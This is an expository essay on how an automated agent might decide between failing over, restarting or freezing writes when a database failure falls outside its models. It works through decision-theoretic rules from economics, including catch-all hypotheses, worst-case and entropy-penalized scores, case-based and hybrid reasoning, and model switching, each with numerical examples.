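In a predictive check, the agent uses a model to simulate many incidents. It picks a feature, such as the number of mismatched records between replicas, and counts how often the simulated value is at least as extreme as the real one. If only 3 in 1,000 simulated disk faults leave at least as many mismatched records as the agent now sees, it has reason to doubt the disk-fault model, even if that model's posterior probability is 99.95%.

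The result depends on which feature the agent chooses. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* applies this kind of check to an evolutionary tree of horseflies. The branch lengths in the simulated trees followed slightly different patterns from those in the inferred trees, which exposed a misspecified model of how the tree branches. In a separate test, the estimates of all the model's parameters were well calibrated, so an agent that checked only those would have missed the error.

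A surprise threshold like Ortoleva's is simpler. The agent sounds an alarm if the denominator in Bayes' rule, 0.0015 in the example, is below some cutoff. A programmer could set the cutoff so that only one in 200 well-understood incidents would trigger the alarm. Even then, if one incident in 200 is novel and all of these trigger the alarm, about half of the alarms will be false.

Lanzani uses a log-likelihood ratio, which compares the best model on the list with the best-fitting distribution of any kind. In the example of 55 heads in 100 tosses, the agent favored the 80% model over the 20% model by a million to one. But a 55% model fits those tosses about eight million times better than the 80% model does. The log-likelihood ratio is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 15.9, or about 0.16 per toss.

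This test needs many observations. For a single set of symptoms, the best-fitting distribution is one that assigns them probability 1, and it will fit far better than any realistic model. So for a one-off failure, the agent has to rely on predictive checks or a threshold. The agent can use these to decide whether to distrust the score of +9.3 for failing over, but not to choose another action.

### A catch-all hypothesis

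The most obvious repair is to add "something else" to the list. The score becomes

V(*a*) = Σ P(*m* | *e*) × U(*a*, *m*) + P(other | *e*) × U(*a*, other)

The agent now needs a prior, a likelihood and a utility for a hypothesis that doesn't specify a cause. The prior is the easiest to supply, since the agent can count how often past incidents had a cause that wasn't on the list. Suppose the prior is 1%, with the remaining 99% split equally between the disk fault and the partition.

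The likelihood is much harder to estimate, because "something else" doesn't predict anything in particular. If the symptoms have a probability of 0.001 under "something else", its posterior is 0.7%. At 0.1 the posterior is 40%, and at 0.5 it is 77%. Nobody can say which of these likelihoods is right, but the choice between acts may depend on it. If an unknown fault would make failing over lose data, at a utility of -100, and freezing writes would still have a utility of -2, freezing beats failing over once the posterior of "something else" exceeds about 10%.

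The utilities are another problem. *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events* (Bordley, 1993) notes that analysts commonly give every act the same utility if something unforeseen happens. The catch-all then adds the same amount to every act's score, so it can't affect the choice. The database agent would fail over even if it were 77% sure that the cause was something else.

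Bordley proposes estimating utilities from similar foreseen events instead. The agent ranks the characteristics of events by importance, finds the foreseen events that share the most important ones with the unforeseen event, and averages each act's utility over them. This is sensible when the new event differs only in minor ways. In the example, however, if an unknown fault looked equally like a disk fault and a partition, failing over would have an estimated utility of (10 + 8) / 2 = 9. This optimistic estimate would come from the same models the agent has reason to doubt. The agent could use past incidents instead, but its rule would no longer be purely model-based.

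Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, attach the catch-all to results instead of causes. They consider two medications that can succeed, fail or have an unknown long-term side effect, which they call "none of the above". Each medication has three possible results, so there are nine combinations, and the patient can fully describe only four. A patient whose choices satisfy their axioms behaves as if the unknown result had a probability and a utility. The utility is low if the patient fears the unknown and high if the patient is excited by it.

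This suits the database agent better, because the chance of an unknown result can differ between acts. Freezing writes changes little, so it probably has a lower chance of an unknown result than making another replica the primary. But the theory infers the utility of the unknown from the choices of someone who already has an attitude toward it. A programmer would have to choose that attitude for the agent.

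The probability of the unknown is also hard to update. Karni and Vierø allow a discovery to decrease it, as when explorers filled in blank areas on the map, or to increase it, as when the structure of DNA led to questions that nobody had thought to ask. So an agent that identifies a new kind of failure can't assume that fewer unknown kinds remain.

### Adding newly conceived possibilities

An agent can wait until it has a new model and then add it, instead of assigning probability in advance to something it can't describe. Bayes' rule does not cover adding a model, but *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes a rule that does. Its example is Columbus, who could have planned for drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a new continent.

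Under their axioms, old possibilities give up probability to new ones in proportion to what they had. If the new model receives probability δ, each old model keeps

P′(*m*) = (1 - δ) × P(*m*)

When a discovery shows that an agent's picture of the world is incomplete, the ratios between the probabilities of its old models stay the same. Karni and Vierø point out that the agent doesn't have to discard the old picture.

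Suppose an engineer suggests that a bug in the replication software has left the other replicas without recent data, and the agent gives this model a probability of 0.3. The probability of a disk fault falls from 0.67 to 0.47, and that of a partition from 0.33 to 0.23. If the bug is real, failing over has a utility of -100, restarting +5 and freezing writes -2. The expected utility is now -23.5 for failing over and -6.7 for restarting, so the agent freezes writes. Its choice depends on whether the right model is among those it considers.

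The rule doesn't specify δ, though, and here any value above about 0.1 rules out failing over. Keeping the old ratios is also questionable, because if the bug can produce false disk alarms, learning about it should weaken the case for a disk fault more than the case for a partition. And the procedure starts only after someone has thought of the new possibility, which may take longer than the agent has.

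### The worst case over the models

A cautious agent might ignore the posteriors and judge each act by the model under which it does worst:

V(*a*) = min over *m* of U(*a*, *m*)

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed this rule, and Gilboa and Schmeidler later derived a version of it from axioms. Marinacci shows that it is the limit of a more moderate rule, in which the agent still averages over models but gives extra weight to those under which the act does badly.

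The worst case for failing over is +8, if the network is at fault. The worst case is -20 for restarting and -2 for freezing, so even this very cautious agent fails over. The calculation leaves out the data loss because neither model includes it as a likely result.

*Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* distinguishes between not knowing what will happen when the probabilities are known (risk), not knowing how much weight each model deserves (ambiguity), and not knowing how the models may be wrong (misspecification). The worst-case rule protects only against ambiguity. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) call an agent "misspecification neutral" if it prefers one act to another whenever the first is better under every model. They prove that, within the family of rules they study, only worst-case agents fit this definition.

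The rule can also be too cautious. If the agent adds the replication bug to its list, the worst case for failing over becomes -100, however improbable the bug is. An agent that considered every imaginable result would find a possible disaster in almost any act, including freezing. Marinacci wonders whether such an agent should count as paranoid. How cautious the rule is therefore depends almost entirely on which models the agent lists, the very thing the agent is least sure about.

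### Penalties for distance from the models

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a rule for agents that use a model but fear it is slightly wrong. The agent imagines an opponent who can replace the model's probabilities with worse ones, but who pays more the further they are from the model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues provide axioms for a version with several models:

V(*a*) = min over *m* and *p* of [expected utility of *a* under *p* + λ × R(*p*, *m*)]

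Here *p* can be any probability distribution over results, and R(*p*, *m*) is its relative entropy from the model. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again, with *p* in place of the truth. The number λ sets the price of departing from the model. An agent with a high λ trusts its models, and in the limit it uses the ordinary worst-case rule. The agent doesn't have to search through every distribution, because the formula simplifies to

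V(*a*) = min over *m* of [-λ × ln(expected value of e^(-*u*/λ) under *m*)]

where *u* is the utility of the result. To apply it to the database, one needs the probabilities behind the expected utilities. Suppose both models give failing over one chance in 1,000 of losing data, at -100, and otherwise a fixed good result that keeps the expected utilities at 10 and 8. With λ = 50, failing over scores 7.7, and with λ = 20 it scores 4.1. With λ = 10, it scores -31.1. Freezing scores -2 throughout, if its result is certain, so an agent with λ = 10 freezes. The opponent has then raised the probability of data loss from 0.1% to 98%.

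This is the only rule so far that can change the choice without a new model or a catch-all. But it can only add weight to dangers that already have some probability under the models, as data loss does here. If both models had ruled out data loss and made +10 and +8 certain, failing over would score +8 for every λ, because the relative entropy penalty is infinite for any result to which a model gives zero probability.

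λ is also hard to choose, since halving it from 20 to 10 turned a moderately good score into a terrible one. The score also depends on how distance is measured. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe a variant with a different distance measure, in which the agent takes an act's expected utility and subtracts the variance of its utility divided by 2λ. With λ = 10, failing over would score +7.4 under this variant instead of -31.1. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the agent can't tell from the failure which one to use.

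Lanzani lets the evidence determine λ. The agent averages the penalized scores over its posterior instead of taking the worst model, and after *t* observations it sets

λ = *c* × *t* / log-likelihood ratio

where *c* is a positive constant. If the models explain the past well, the ratio stays small, λ is high, and the agent behaves almost like an ordinary Bayesian. If they keep failing, λ falls and the agent becomes more cautious.

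Lanzani proves that, under certain conditions and for a suitable *c*, such an agent has two properties. Its long-run average utility is never much lower than what it could have guaranteed itself, and if one of its models is close enough to the truth, it does almost as well as if it had known the truth. An agent that adjusts λ much faster or much more slowly can lose one of these properties. The ordinary Bayesian who keeps betting on tails lacks the first property.

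This rule reacts too slowly to a single surprise, though. Suppose the agent's models explained 1,000 observations well, and it then sees symptoms that its best model gave a probability of 0.001. That adds at most 6.9 to the log-likelihood ratio, or about 0.007 per observation. In the coin example, where the models were plainly wrong, the ratio was 0.16 per observation.

The rule can also make an agent cycle between policies. Lanzani describes a central bank that follows a cautious policy, finds that its models explain the results well, and grows confident enough to try an aggressive one. The models then fail, and the bank returns to caution before repeating the cycle. A bank may survive this, but an agent that kept returning to failovers would risk permanent data loss each time. The guarantee about average utility wouldn't prevent such a loss, since the effect of any single finite loss on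 the average shrinks toward zero over time.

### What models do better than cases

The agent still has reason to keep its models, because a model can predict the result of an act that nobody has tried. Suppose the agent considers restoring every replica from last night's backup. Under the case-based rule, it has to look for a similar act in memory. But a simple model of how backups work implies that the company would lose everything written since last night, whether the disk or the network is at fault.

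An agent can also use a model to work out why an act has the results it does, and so apply a lesson more widely. Karni and Vierø recount how French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. A record of many infected patients in beds with water bowls might have led the doctors to remove the bowls. But the Americans who later built the canal understood the mosquito's role, so they could target every pool of stagnant water and eradicate the disease.

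Finally, the agent can use models to identify which tests are worth running. Suppose it can send a message between two machines, and the message would get through 95% of the time with a disk fault but only 5% of the time with a partition. If the message gets through, the posterior probability of a disk fault rises from 67% to 97%. But the agent would fail over in either case, so the test can't improve its choice.

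A better test checks the assumption, shared by both models, that the new primary will have the recent data. Failing over has a high utility under either model only if this is true. The agent can check by comparing the last change recorded on each replica. If the other replicas are behind, failing over will lose data no matter which fault caused the symptoms.

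## Rules that combine cases and models

For the database, the case-based sum favors restarting the primary, while the model-based rule favors failing over. An agent that uses both must decide how much weight to give each. A fixed split, such as half and half, would work poorly because the agent should trust the models more after a long run of good predictions than after a surprise. Economists have proposed two ways to shift the weight automatically when the models fail.

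### Histories, general rules and analogies

In *Dynamics of Inductive Inference in a Unified Framework*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2011) consider a forecaster who predicts each year whether the price of oil will rise. The forecaster first learns whether demand has grown and whether conflict in the Middle East has worsened, then predicts, and then sees what the price does. A complete history records these facts about demand, conflict and price for every year, including future years.

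In this framework, a conjecture is a set of complete histories, and the forecaster gives each conjecture a weight. Some conjectures contain a single history and so fix every detail in advance. Others contain all the histories that fit a general rule, such as "whenever conflict worsens, the price rises". An analogy is also a conjecture. For example, the conjecture that this year's price will move as it did in 1991 contains every history in which the price moves the same way in both years.

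To make a prediction, the forecaster drops every conjecture that past events have contradicted. For each possible price movement, the forecaster adds up the weights of the surviving conjectures that imply it, and predicts the movement with the larger total. The forecaster ignores conjectures that imply nothing about the current year, such as the rule about conflict in a year when conflict eases.

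Bayesian reasoning is the special case in which all the weight is on single histories. Dropping the histories that the evidence contradicts and comparing the weights of the rest gives the same relative probabilities as Bayes' rule. If all the weight is on analogies, and each analogy's weight depends on how similar its two years are, the prediction comes from a similarity-weighted count of past outcomes. If all the weight is on general rules, the reasoning is rule-based. Forecasters can also mix the three. Gilboa and colleagues mention a hedge fund manager who told them the fund used all three to predict mortgage defaults.

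### What a surprise does to the weights

Suppose single histories have 0.99 of the total weight, and the analogies that bear on the next prediction have 0.001. If the latest event was ordinary, with a probability of 0.5 under the single histories, the weight of those histories falls to 0.495, and the analogies have only 0.2% of the weight behind the next prediction. But if the event had a probability of 0.0001, the weight of the single histories falls to 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099. The analogies still have 0.001, so their share is 0.001 / 0.001099, or about 91%.

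The analogies gain influence only because the single histories have lost it, and are no more credible than before. Gilboa and colleagues interpret the small weight outside the single histories as the forecaster's doubt about their own probabilities, which has little effect until something very improbable happens. If the event had a probability of zero, Bayes' rule would give no answer, but the procedure would still produce a prediction, based only on analogies and general rules.

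The abstract of the 2013 version of *Dynamics of inductive inference in a unified framework* describes an agent that uses probabilistic models until something unexpected happens, then falls back on cases and general rules, and returns to probabilities once it has enough data to build a new model.

However, every observation reduces the weight of single histories, even an unsurprising one, because it contradicts all the histories in which something else happened. Thirteen tosses of a fair coin leave the single histories with a weight of 0.99 / 8,192, or about 0.00012, which is nearly as little as the one-in-10,000 event left them. An agent that applied this arithmetic to a server log could stop relying on its models after a few hours of routine entries.

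### Why Bayesian reasoning can fade away

Gilboa and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, the weight of single histories shrinks to zero relative to the weight of analogies, whatever happens. First, the forecaster must give some weight to both. Second, the forecaster must know little about the process, meaning that the ratio between the probabilities of any two histories of the same length can grow no faster than a polynomial in that length. Third, the weights of the analogies must not fall too fast over time.

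The proof works by counting conjectures. With two possible outcomes per period, there are about a million histories of 20 periods and a billion of 30. If all are equally probable, the single histories keep only about a millionth of their weight after 20 observations. But only 20 analogies are relevant to the next prediction, one for each past period, so each can have a much larger share. Suppose single histories start with a weight of 0.99, and the relevant analogies together hold 0.005 / *t*² after *t* observations. The analogies' share of the combined weight is then 5% after 10 observations, 93% after 20 and 99.98% after 30.

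Gilboa and colleagues reject the interpretation that this proves cases are better than models. The proof doesn't depend on whether the analogies predict well. Another class of conjectures would win in the same way if the number of conjectures in it grew slowly enough and some of them always made a prediction.

One could also object that the comparison is unfair because a single history that has survived 100 periods has made 100 correct predictions, whereas an analogy between the current period and an earlier one has made none. Gilboa and colleagues reply that if the forecaster began by giving similar weights to all possible histories, some were bound to survive, so their success is unimpressive. This seems right. An agent that generates thousands of explanations and keeps one that fits its log has little reason to trust that explanation.

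Bayesian reasoning can keep its weight when the forecaster knows more about the process. Suppose the forecaster expects alternating blocks of *k* zeros and *k* ones but doesn't know *k*, and gives each block length a weight of 0.99 / 2^*k*. If the true length is 3, the correct history keeps its weight of about 0.12 forever, while the weight of the relevant analogies falls toward zero. If the process has no such cycle, events eventually contradict all of these histories, and only the analogies remain.

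Knowing the form of the process isn't always enough to keep analogies from outweighing models. In another of their examples, each outcome is an independent draw, and the forecaster knows that the chance of a 1 is either 1/4 or 3/4. The analogies still outweigh the single histories, because any exact sequence becomes exponentially improbable as it gets longer. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that the forecaster predict the average outcome instead of the exact sequence. A model's failure to predict every detail is a poor reason for an agent to abandon it.

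Whether an agent comes to rely on theories or analogies also depends on how complex the world is. Gayer and Gilboa (2012), in *Analogies and Theories*, replace single histories with theories whose predictions a computer program could calculate. If one of these theories is true, it keeps its initial weight while the weight of the relevant analogies falls to zero, so the agent comes to rely on theories. If the world is too complex for any such theory to describe, the agent can come to rely on analogies instead. In their example, models predict tomorrow's weather very well, but a forecast for a day next year is usually an average of past years. Theories do even better when the agents' own predictions determine the outcome, as with a social norm, because sharing a theory can then make it true.

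Random data can make a theory look convincing for a while. A long series of coin tosses will contain runs of heads, during which the rule "heads from now on" gains influence over the forecast. The next tail refutes it, and the forecaster goes back to counting past outcomes. An agent that searches its incident log for regularities will sometimes find one that arose by chance and has not yet been refuted.

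### Scoring acts by cases and models together

This framework covers predictions but not choices. Its conjectures either fit the evidence or do not, whereas the database agent's models assign probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues address both limitations in their 2020 paper on theories and cases. Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson presented an earlier version of the idea in *Cases and Scenarios in Decisions Under Uncertainty*. There, an agent looks ahead to possible scenarios but also looks back at past cases, because it may not be sure that its list of scenarios is complete.

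In the 2020 model, the support for the prediction that act *a* will lead to result *r* is

support(*r*) = σ(*C*) + Σ *w*(*m*) × P(*r* | *m*, *a*)

Here *C* is the set of past problems in which *a* led to *r*, σ(*C*) is its joint similarity weight, and *w*(*m*) is the weight of model *m*. The agent can turn the support for each result into a probability by dividing it by the total support for all results.

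To choose between acts, the agent adds the case-based score to the model-based score. In the simplest version, where each case contributes separately, the hybrid score is

H(*a*) = Σ *s*(*p*, *q*) × *u*(*r*) + Σ *w*(*m*) × U(*a*, *m*)

Gilboa and colleagues derive a more general form of this score from conditions on how a person ranks acts. The person must be able to rank acts even when the past records and future prospects attached to them are imaginary. For example, they must be able to say whether they would fight the reigning boxing champion if all their earlier fights had made them rich and their models predicted that this one would too.

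The conditions are fairly mild. The person's comparisons must be consistent, better results must never make an act less attractive, and small changes in results must not cause sudden jumps. The person must also judge trade-offs between results the same way whether the results come from past cases or from models. Finally, there must be a neutral past result, the aspiration level, that is the same for every act and leaves an act exactly as attractive as if it had no record. By the representation theorem, a person ranks acts as if by adding a score for past results to an expected utility over models if and only if they meet these conditions.

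The general form lets a set of cases count for less than the sum of its members. Gilboa and colleagues argue that 100 cases with the same result may bring someone close to certainty, so another 100 add little. This would reduce the sum's bias against safe acts that an organization uses often. Suppose the models have a total weight of 1 and memory holds 93 cases of freezing writes, each with similarity 0.4 and utility -2. If every case counts separately, freezing has a hybrid score of -76.4, so the agent restarts the primary, which scores -9.7. If the 93 cases have a joint weight of 2, freezing scores -6 and the agent chooses it.

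### Do the models lose weight after a surprise?

Gilboa and colleagues intend their model to explain why the analyst forecast a fall in the Dow after the September 11 attacks. On an ordinary day, the analyst's theories would already reflect past prices, so the cases would have almost no additional weight. After the attacks, the theories had very little weight left, while Pearl Harbor had a high similarity weight.

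Decision-makers who shift to reasoning from cases still have to work out what the cases imply. HEC Paris' *Black Swans Upend Logic* describes a columnist at the financial weekly *Barron's* who used Pearl Harbor, among other crises, to reassure readers that share prices had been resilient. A forecast of resilience and a forecast of a first-day fall could both be right, since prices can fall at first and recover later. But an investor deciding whether to sell would have needed to know which lesson to draw from the case.

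The 2020 working paper updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule, which includes a division that makes them add up to 1 after every observation. A surprise can therefore change the models' relative weights, but it can't reduce their total weight relative to the cases. In the abstract of the journal version, however, Gilboa and colleagues mention only the multiplication by each model's conditional probability, and say that a "black swan", an event that is a surprise under every theory, would shift the weight to cases. Multiplication without division would have that effect.

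The difference matters in the database example. Suppose the two models start with a weight of 50 each, and the symptoms have a probability of 0.002 under the first and 0.001 under the second. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.1 and 0.05, a total of 0.15. The agent can use these weights as they are or rescale them to add up to 1 or to the original 100.

| | No rescaling (total 0.15) | Rescaled to 1 | Rescaled to 100 |
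|---|---|---|---|
| Fail over | -72.6 | -64.7 | +859.3 |
| Restart | +0.25 | -9.7 | -1,164.7 |
| Freeze writes and call a person | -1.1 | -2.8 | -200.8 |
| Choice | Restart | Freeze | Fail over |

Each treatment leads to a different act, though the agent has the same cases, models and evidence. Only the version without rescaling takes into account how improbable the symptoms are. If the symptoms had been ordinary, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the models would have kept a total weight of 15, and failing over would have won with a score of +66. With rescaling, the scores would have been the same as for the very improbable symptoms.

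The representation theorem allows a shift from models to cases, because the ranking depends only on the ratio between similarity weights and model weights. In their proof, Gilboa and colleagues divide each act's score by the total weight of the models, so the model weights sum to 1 and the similarity weights scale accordingly. A loss of trust in the models would then appear as larger similarity weights. For example, with a surviving model weight of 0.15, the data-loss case would count 0.8 / 0.15 ≈ 5.3 instead of 0.8. But the theorem describes preferences at one moment, and neither it nor the update formula makes the agent increase its similarity weights after a surprise.

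Leaving out the division doesn't fully solve the problem, because the choice then depends on how detailed the evidence is. Suppose the models start with a total weight of 1,000, of which 1.5 remains, so the agent freezes writes. If the agent also includes an irrelevant reading from its log, such as the last digit of a process number, which had a probability of 0.1 under both models, their weight falls to 0.15 and the agent restarts the primary instead.

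The total weight of the models can't recover either, because multiplying by a probability never increases it. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that people who avoid flying after a plane crash soon return to normal because the crash fades from memory and uneventful flights make some theories look better again. Without division, uneventful flights can raise one theory relative to another but can't restore the models' total weight, so only the fading memory would bring travelers back.

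A better approach might be to compare the probability of the evidence with the probability that the models usually give to observations described in the same detail. In the example, the models gave the symptoms an average probability of 0.0015, compared with 0.15 for ordinary symptoms, so the agent would multiply the models' weight by 0.01. An initial weight of 100 would fall to 1, and the agent would freeze writes. An irrelevant digit would lower both probabilities by the same factor, so it wouldn't affect the weight. The models' weight could also recover when they predicted better than usual. But the agent would have to decide which observations are comparable, which is itself a judgment of similarity.

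### How much a model should count against a case

Even with a good update rule, someone has to set the initial weight of models relative to cases. In the example, the agent restarts if the surviving model weight is below about 0.29, freezes writes if it is between 0.29 and 6.5, and fails over if it is higher. Without rescaling, these limits correspond to initial weights of about 193 and 4,300. Freezing writes ranks second under both the case-based sum and the model-based rule, so the combined rule chooses it over a wide range of weights.

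Gilboa and colleagues treat the exchange rate as part of a person's "cognitive style". They imagine three investors considering a new cancer treatment. John trusts the calculations that predict a large profit. Sarah finds no fault with them but remembers many convincing startups that failed. Rachel knows as few cases as John but gives them more weight because she doubts that even careful calculations cover every possibility. Sarah may differ from John only in knowing more cases, but Rachel has a different exchange rate.

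A person's exchange rate between cases and models can be inferred from their choices. Suppose the database company's operators say that a model-based forecast of +20 would just offset the data-loss case, leaving them indifferent between an act with both and a neutral act. The case must then have 20 / 100 = 0.2 times the weight of all the models together. Because its similarity weight is 0.8, the models have a weight of 4 on the same scale, so the agent should freeze writes. The operators would have to answer with the surprise in mind, since they might give the models far more weight on an ordinary day.

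This makes the agent agree with its operators, who may be wrong. The exchange rate could instead be chosen to limit the damage in the worst case, but Gilboa and colleagues show that, for predictions, this prevents the forecaster from learning. The weights that minimize the worst possible error give every outcome equal support after every history, so with two possible outcomes the forecaster is wrong half the time. Any other choice of weights does worse against some sequence of events. To do better, the forecaster needs to know something about the process that produces the events.

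An agent could also give weight to methods instead of individual conjectures. Gilboa and colleagues use the example of comets that return at regular intervals, with a different interval for each comet. The method "find the interval that best fits this comet" keeps succeeding across comets, so there is reason to trust it. In the same way, an agent could record how well its cases and its models each predicted the results of past failures, or learn from past episodes when to rely on which. Either approach is more convincing than choosing a weight in advance. But when the agent faces a failure that its models did not predict, only past failures of that kind are relevant, and it may have seen very few.

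### Counting the same evidence twice

Engineers usually build models from past incidents, so an agent that also keeps those incidents in memory may count them twice. Suppose that after the earlier data loss, engineers revised both models to include a 10% chance that failing over loses data. The expected utility of failing over drops from +10 to -1 under a disk fault and from +8 to -2.8 under a partition. Weighted by the posteriors of 2/3 and 1/3, the average is -1.6, still slightly better than -2 for freezing writes.

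If the revised models already include everything relevant from the past cases, the cases should get no further weight, and failing over is the better choice by a narrow margin. If the agent keeps the old similarity weights and gives the models a total weight of 1, failing over scores -75.6, and the agent freezes writes. The right choice depends on whether a 10% chance of data loss reflects everything relevant about the earlier incident.

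Gilboa and colleagues recognize the problem and interpret their similarity weights as "similarity-in-context", the weight a case deserves given what the models already contain. A past case that closely resembles the present situation may therefore deserve almost no weight. They expect cases to lose weight as an agent forms new models from them, but leave the details of that process to future work.

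If an agent reduced the weight of a case because its models already accounted for it, and those models then fail, the agent may need to restore the original weight. It should therefore keep the original record and its undiscounted similarity weight, even when a model seems to make them redundant. The agent could also discount cases according to how well the models predict them. A routine disk fault would then count for little, while a data loss to which the models still assign almost no probability would keep its full weight.

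### Switching to another model

An agent can also respond to a surprise without using cases. Ortoleva describes an agent that ranks several models by plausibility but uses only the most plausible one. If that model gave new evidence a probability at or below the surprise threshold, the agent updates the plausibility of every model by Bayes' rule and switches to the one that now ranks highest. Otherwise it keeps its model and updates as usual.

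Suppose the database agent assigns a plausibility of 0.6 to the disk fault, 0.3 to the partition and 0.1 to the replication bug. The probability of the symptoms is 0.002 under the disk fault model, 0.001 under the partition model and 0.02 under the bug model. The agent starts by assuming a disk fault, but rejects that model because 0.002 is below its threshold of 0.01. It then updates the plausibilities to 0.34 for the disk fault, 0.09 for the partition and 0.57 for the bug. The agent adopts the bug model and restarts the primary, which has a utility of +5 if the bug is real.

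An ordinary Bayesian agent with the same numbers would average over all three models. Restarting would score -3.6, because it does so much harm if the disk is at fault, so the agent would freeze writes, which scores -2. Ortoleva's agent notices that its model has failed but then treats the new model as certain, ignoring a 34% chance of a disk fault. With a threshold of 0.001, it would have kept the disk model and failed over.

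Ortoleva gives several reasons why someone might use one model at a time. Estimating many models takes a lot of work, people tend to ignore small probabilities, and simpler theories may predict better because they are less likely to overfit past data. These reasons are more persuasive for an investor who can adjust a portfolio later than for an agent about to take an irreversible action.

Ortoleva derives the rule from standard conditions on preferences and a new one that rules out circular reactions to news. Suppose a person who learns A becomes certain of B, one who learns B becomes certain of C, and one who learns C becomes certain of A. The new condition requires the person's preferences to be the same after learning A as after learning C. With a threshold of zero, the person is an ordinary Bayesian except after events with a probability of zero, where Bayes' rule is undefined and they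 choose a new model.

Changing models in this way breaks Bayes' rule, which can expose an agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2010) shows that an agent that almost always follows Bayes' rule and only rarely changes its model can suffer only "small" Dutch books. But *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that some non-Bayesian ways of updating can outperform Bayes' rule when the models are misspecified. *Alternatives to Bayesian Updating* (Ortoleva, 2024), a survey of departures from Bayes' rule, treats questioning one's initial probabilities separately from mere bias.

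Ortoleva's rule has a sharp cutoff, whereas the hybrid score without rescaling shifts gradually. Ortoleva's agent also needs a better model on its list. If the replication bug were missing from that list, the agent would reject the disk model and then adopt it again, because it would still rank first. A hybrid agent instead needs a relevant case, which it may have even if nobody has worked out the cause. Both approaches depend on how detailed the evidence is, because each added reading makes the evidence less probable.

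### How different are the two rules?

The contrast between cases and models may also be less sharp than it looks. *Expected utility and case-based reasoning* (Matsui, 2000) proves an equivalence between the two theories, so an observer may be unable to tell from an agent's choices alone which one it is using.

The case-based sum becomes an expected utility if the agent treats each case as a possible state of the world, in which today's failure will go as that incident did. The database agent has six cases, with a total similarity of 2.5. The data-loss case has a similarity of 0.8, so its state has a probability of 0.8 / 2.5 = 32%. In that state, failing over has a utility of -100, and the two acts that nobody took in the incident have a utility of 0. Across all six states, the expected utility is -29.6 for failing over, +0.8 for restarting and -0.32 for freezing. These are the case-based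 sums divided by 2.5, so the ranking is the same.

This is a strange way to describe a database, because nothing about the earlier data loss suggests that restarting or freezing would have had a neutral result. The zeros are there only to reproduce the sum. The probabilities also don't behave like ordinary beliefs, because the agent gets new similarity weights for each new problem, and nothing requires these to follow from the old ones by Bayes' rule. So even when the rules recommend the same act, they differ in what the agent has to know and in how it learns.

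Under the same construction, an agent using the hybrid rule with a surviving model weight of 0.15 after a surprise acts like a Bayesian who gives 6% of the probability to the two models and 94% to the six states built from past incidents. Those states serve as a catch-all hypothesis, but unlike an ordinary catch-all, they have a separate utility for each act, which the cases provide. The 94% depends on the exchange rate the agent started with. If the initial model weight were 10,000 instead of 100, the states would have only 14% of the probability, and the agent would fail over.

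## When similarity weights can be trusted

After a surprise, a hybrid rule relies more on past cases, so the agent's choice depends more on its similarity weights. The database example assumed its weights, such as 0.8 for the incident that lost data. Case-based decision theory doesn't supply them either, because the original theory doesn't assume any particular form for the similarity function (Contiggiani, Delbianco and Tohmé, 2021, *A Graph-based Similarity Function for CBDT*). An agent can learn the weights from the results of past cases or calculate them by comparing the wording of incident reports, which is the usual method in AI agents. Both methods work best with many cases and a stable system, and an agent facing a novel failure may have neither.

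### Learning the weights from past results

Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems*, describe each problem by a list of numerical features. The similarity of two problems *x* and *x*′ is

*s*(*x*, *x*′) = e^(-Σ *w*ⱼ × (*x*ⱼ - *x*′ⱼ)²)

The sum runs over the features, and the non-negative number *w*ⱼ measures how much feature *j* matters. Similarity is 1 when two problems agree on every feature that matters, and it falls toward 0 as they differ more. The agent predicts the similarity-weighted average of past results. Statisticians call this kernel estimation, and psychologists arrived at a very similar formula while studying how people sort objects into categories.

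The agent looks for the feature weights *w*ⱼ that give the smallest average squared error when it predicts each case's result from the other cases in memory. Argenziano and Gilboa add a small fixed penalty for each feature with a positive weight, to favor using fewer features.

Four cases adapted from one of their proofs show how this works. Suppose that in four past failovers, the new primary was 0, 1, 3 and 4 seconds behind the old one, and only the last two failovers lost data. The agent predicts each outcome from the other three cases, with 1 for a loss and 0 for no loss. If the delay has a weight of zero, those three cases count equally, so the agent predicts 2/3 for each failover without a loss and 1/3 for each failover with one. The average squared error is 0.44. If the delay has a weight of 1, the closest case dominates each prediction and the error drops to about 0.001, so the agent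 learns that the delay matters.

Argenziano and Gilboa prove that fitting similarity weights to past cases works well when there are many cases and few features. They assume that the result is a continuous function of a fixed list of features, and that the cases are independent and cover the whole range of possible problems. With enough cases and a small enough penalty per feature, all the near-best fits almost certainly use exactly the features that affect the result. These fits may weight the features differently, but the weights are all large, so the agent relies on very similar cases and its predictions hardly vary from fit to fit. Their example is the boiling point of water, where only a few conditions matter and anyone can run more experiments.

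They use revolutions as an example of the opposite situation, with few cases and many possibly relevant features. If the number of features grows fast enough relative to the number of cases, there will usually be several near-best fits that use different features, and no near-best fit that uses all of those features together. Two agents with the same records can then disagree about which cases are similar, with no way to tell from the records who is right.

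The best fit may also be hard to find. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that deciding whether any set of weights achieves a given error is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size. The difficulty comes from the penalty per feature, because the agent has to choose which features to include, and 500 features allow about 10^150 combinations. For an AI agent, this is probably less of a problem than the lack of a unique answer. An approximate search will often find weights that fit well, but the agent will not know how many other sets would fit equally well.

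### Eight incidents and 500 log features

Suppose the database company has records of eight failovers, four of which lost data. For each one, the agent extracts 500 yes-or-no features from the logs, such as whether a backup was running. Suppose also that each feature is "yes" or "no" at random, regardless of whether data was lost.

There are 256 ways to assign "yes" and "no" to eight incidents. Two of them separate the losses from the successes exactly, one with "yes" for every loss and "no" for every success, and the other with the reverse. Each feature therefore has a 2/256 chance of a perfect match. Among 500 features, the expected number of perfect matches is about four, and the chance of at least one is 98%.

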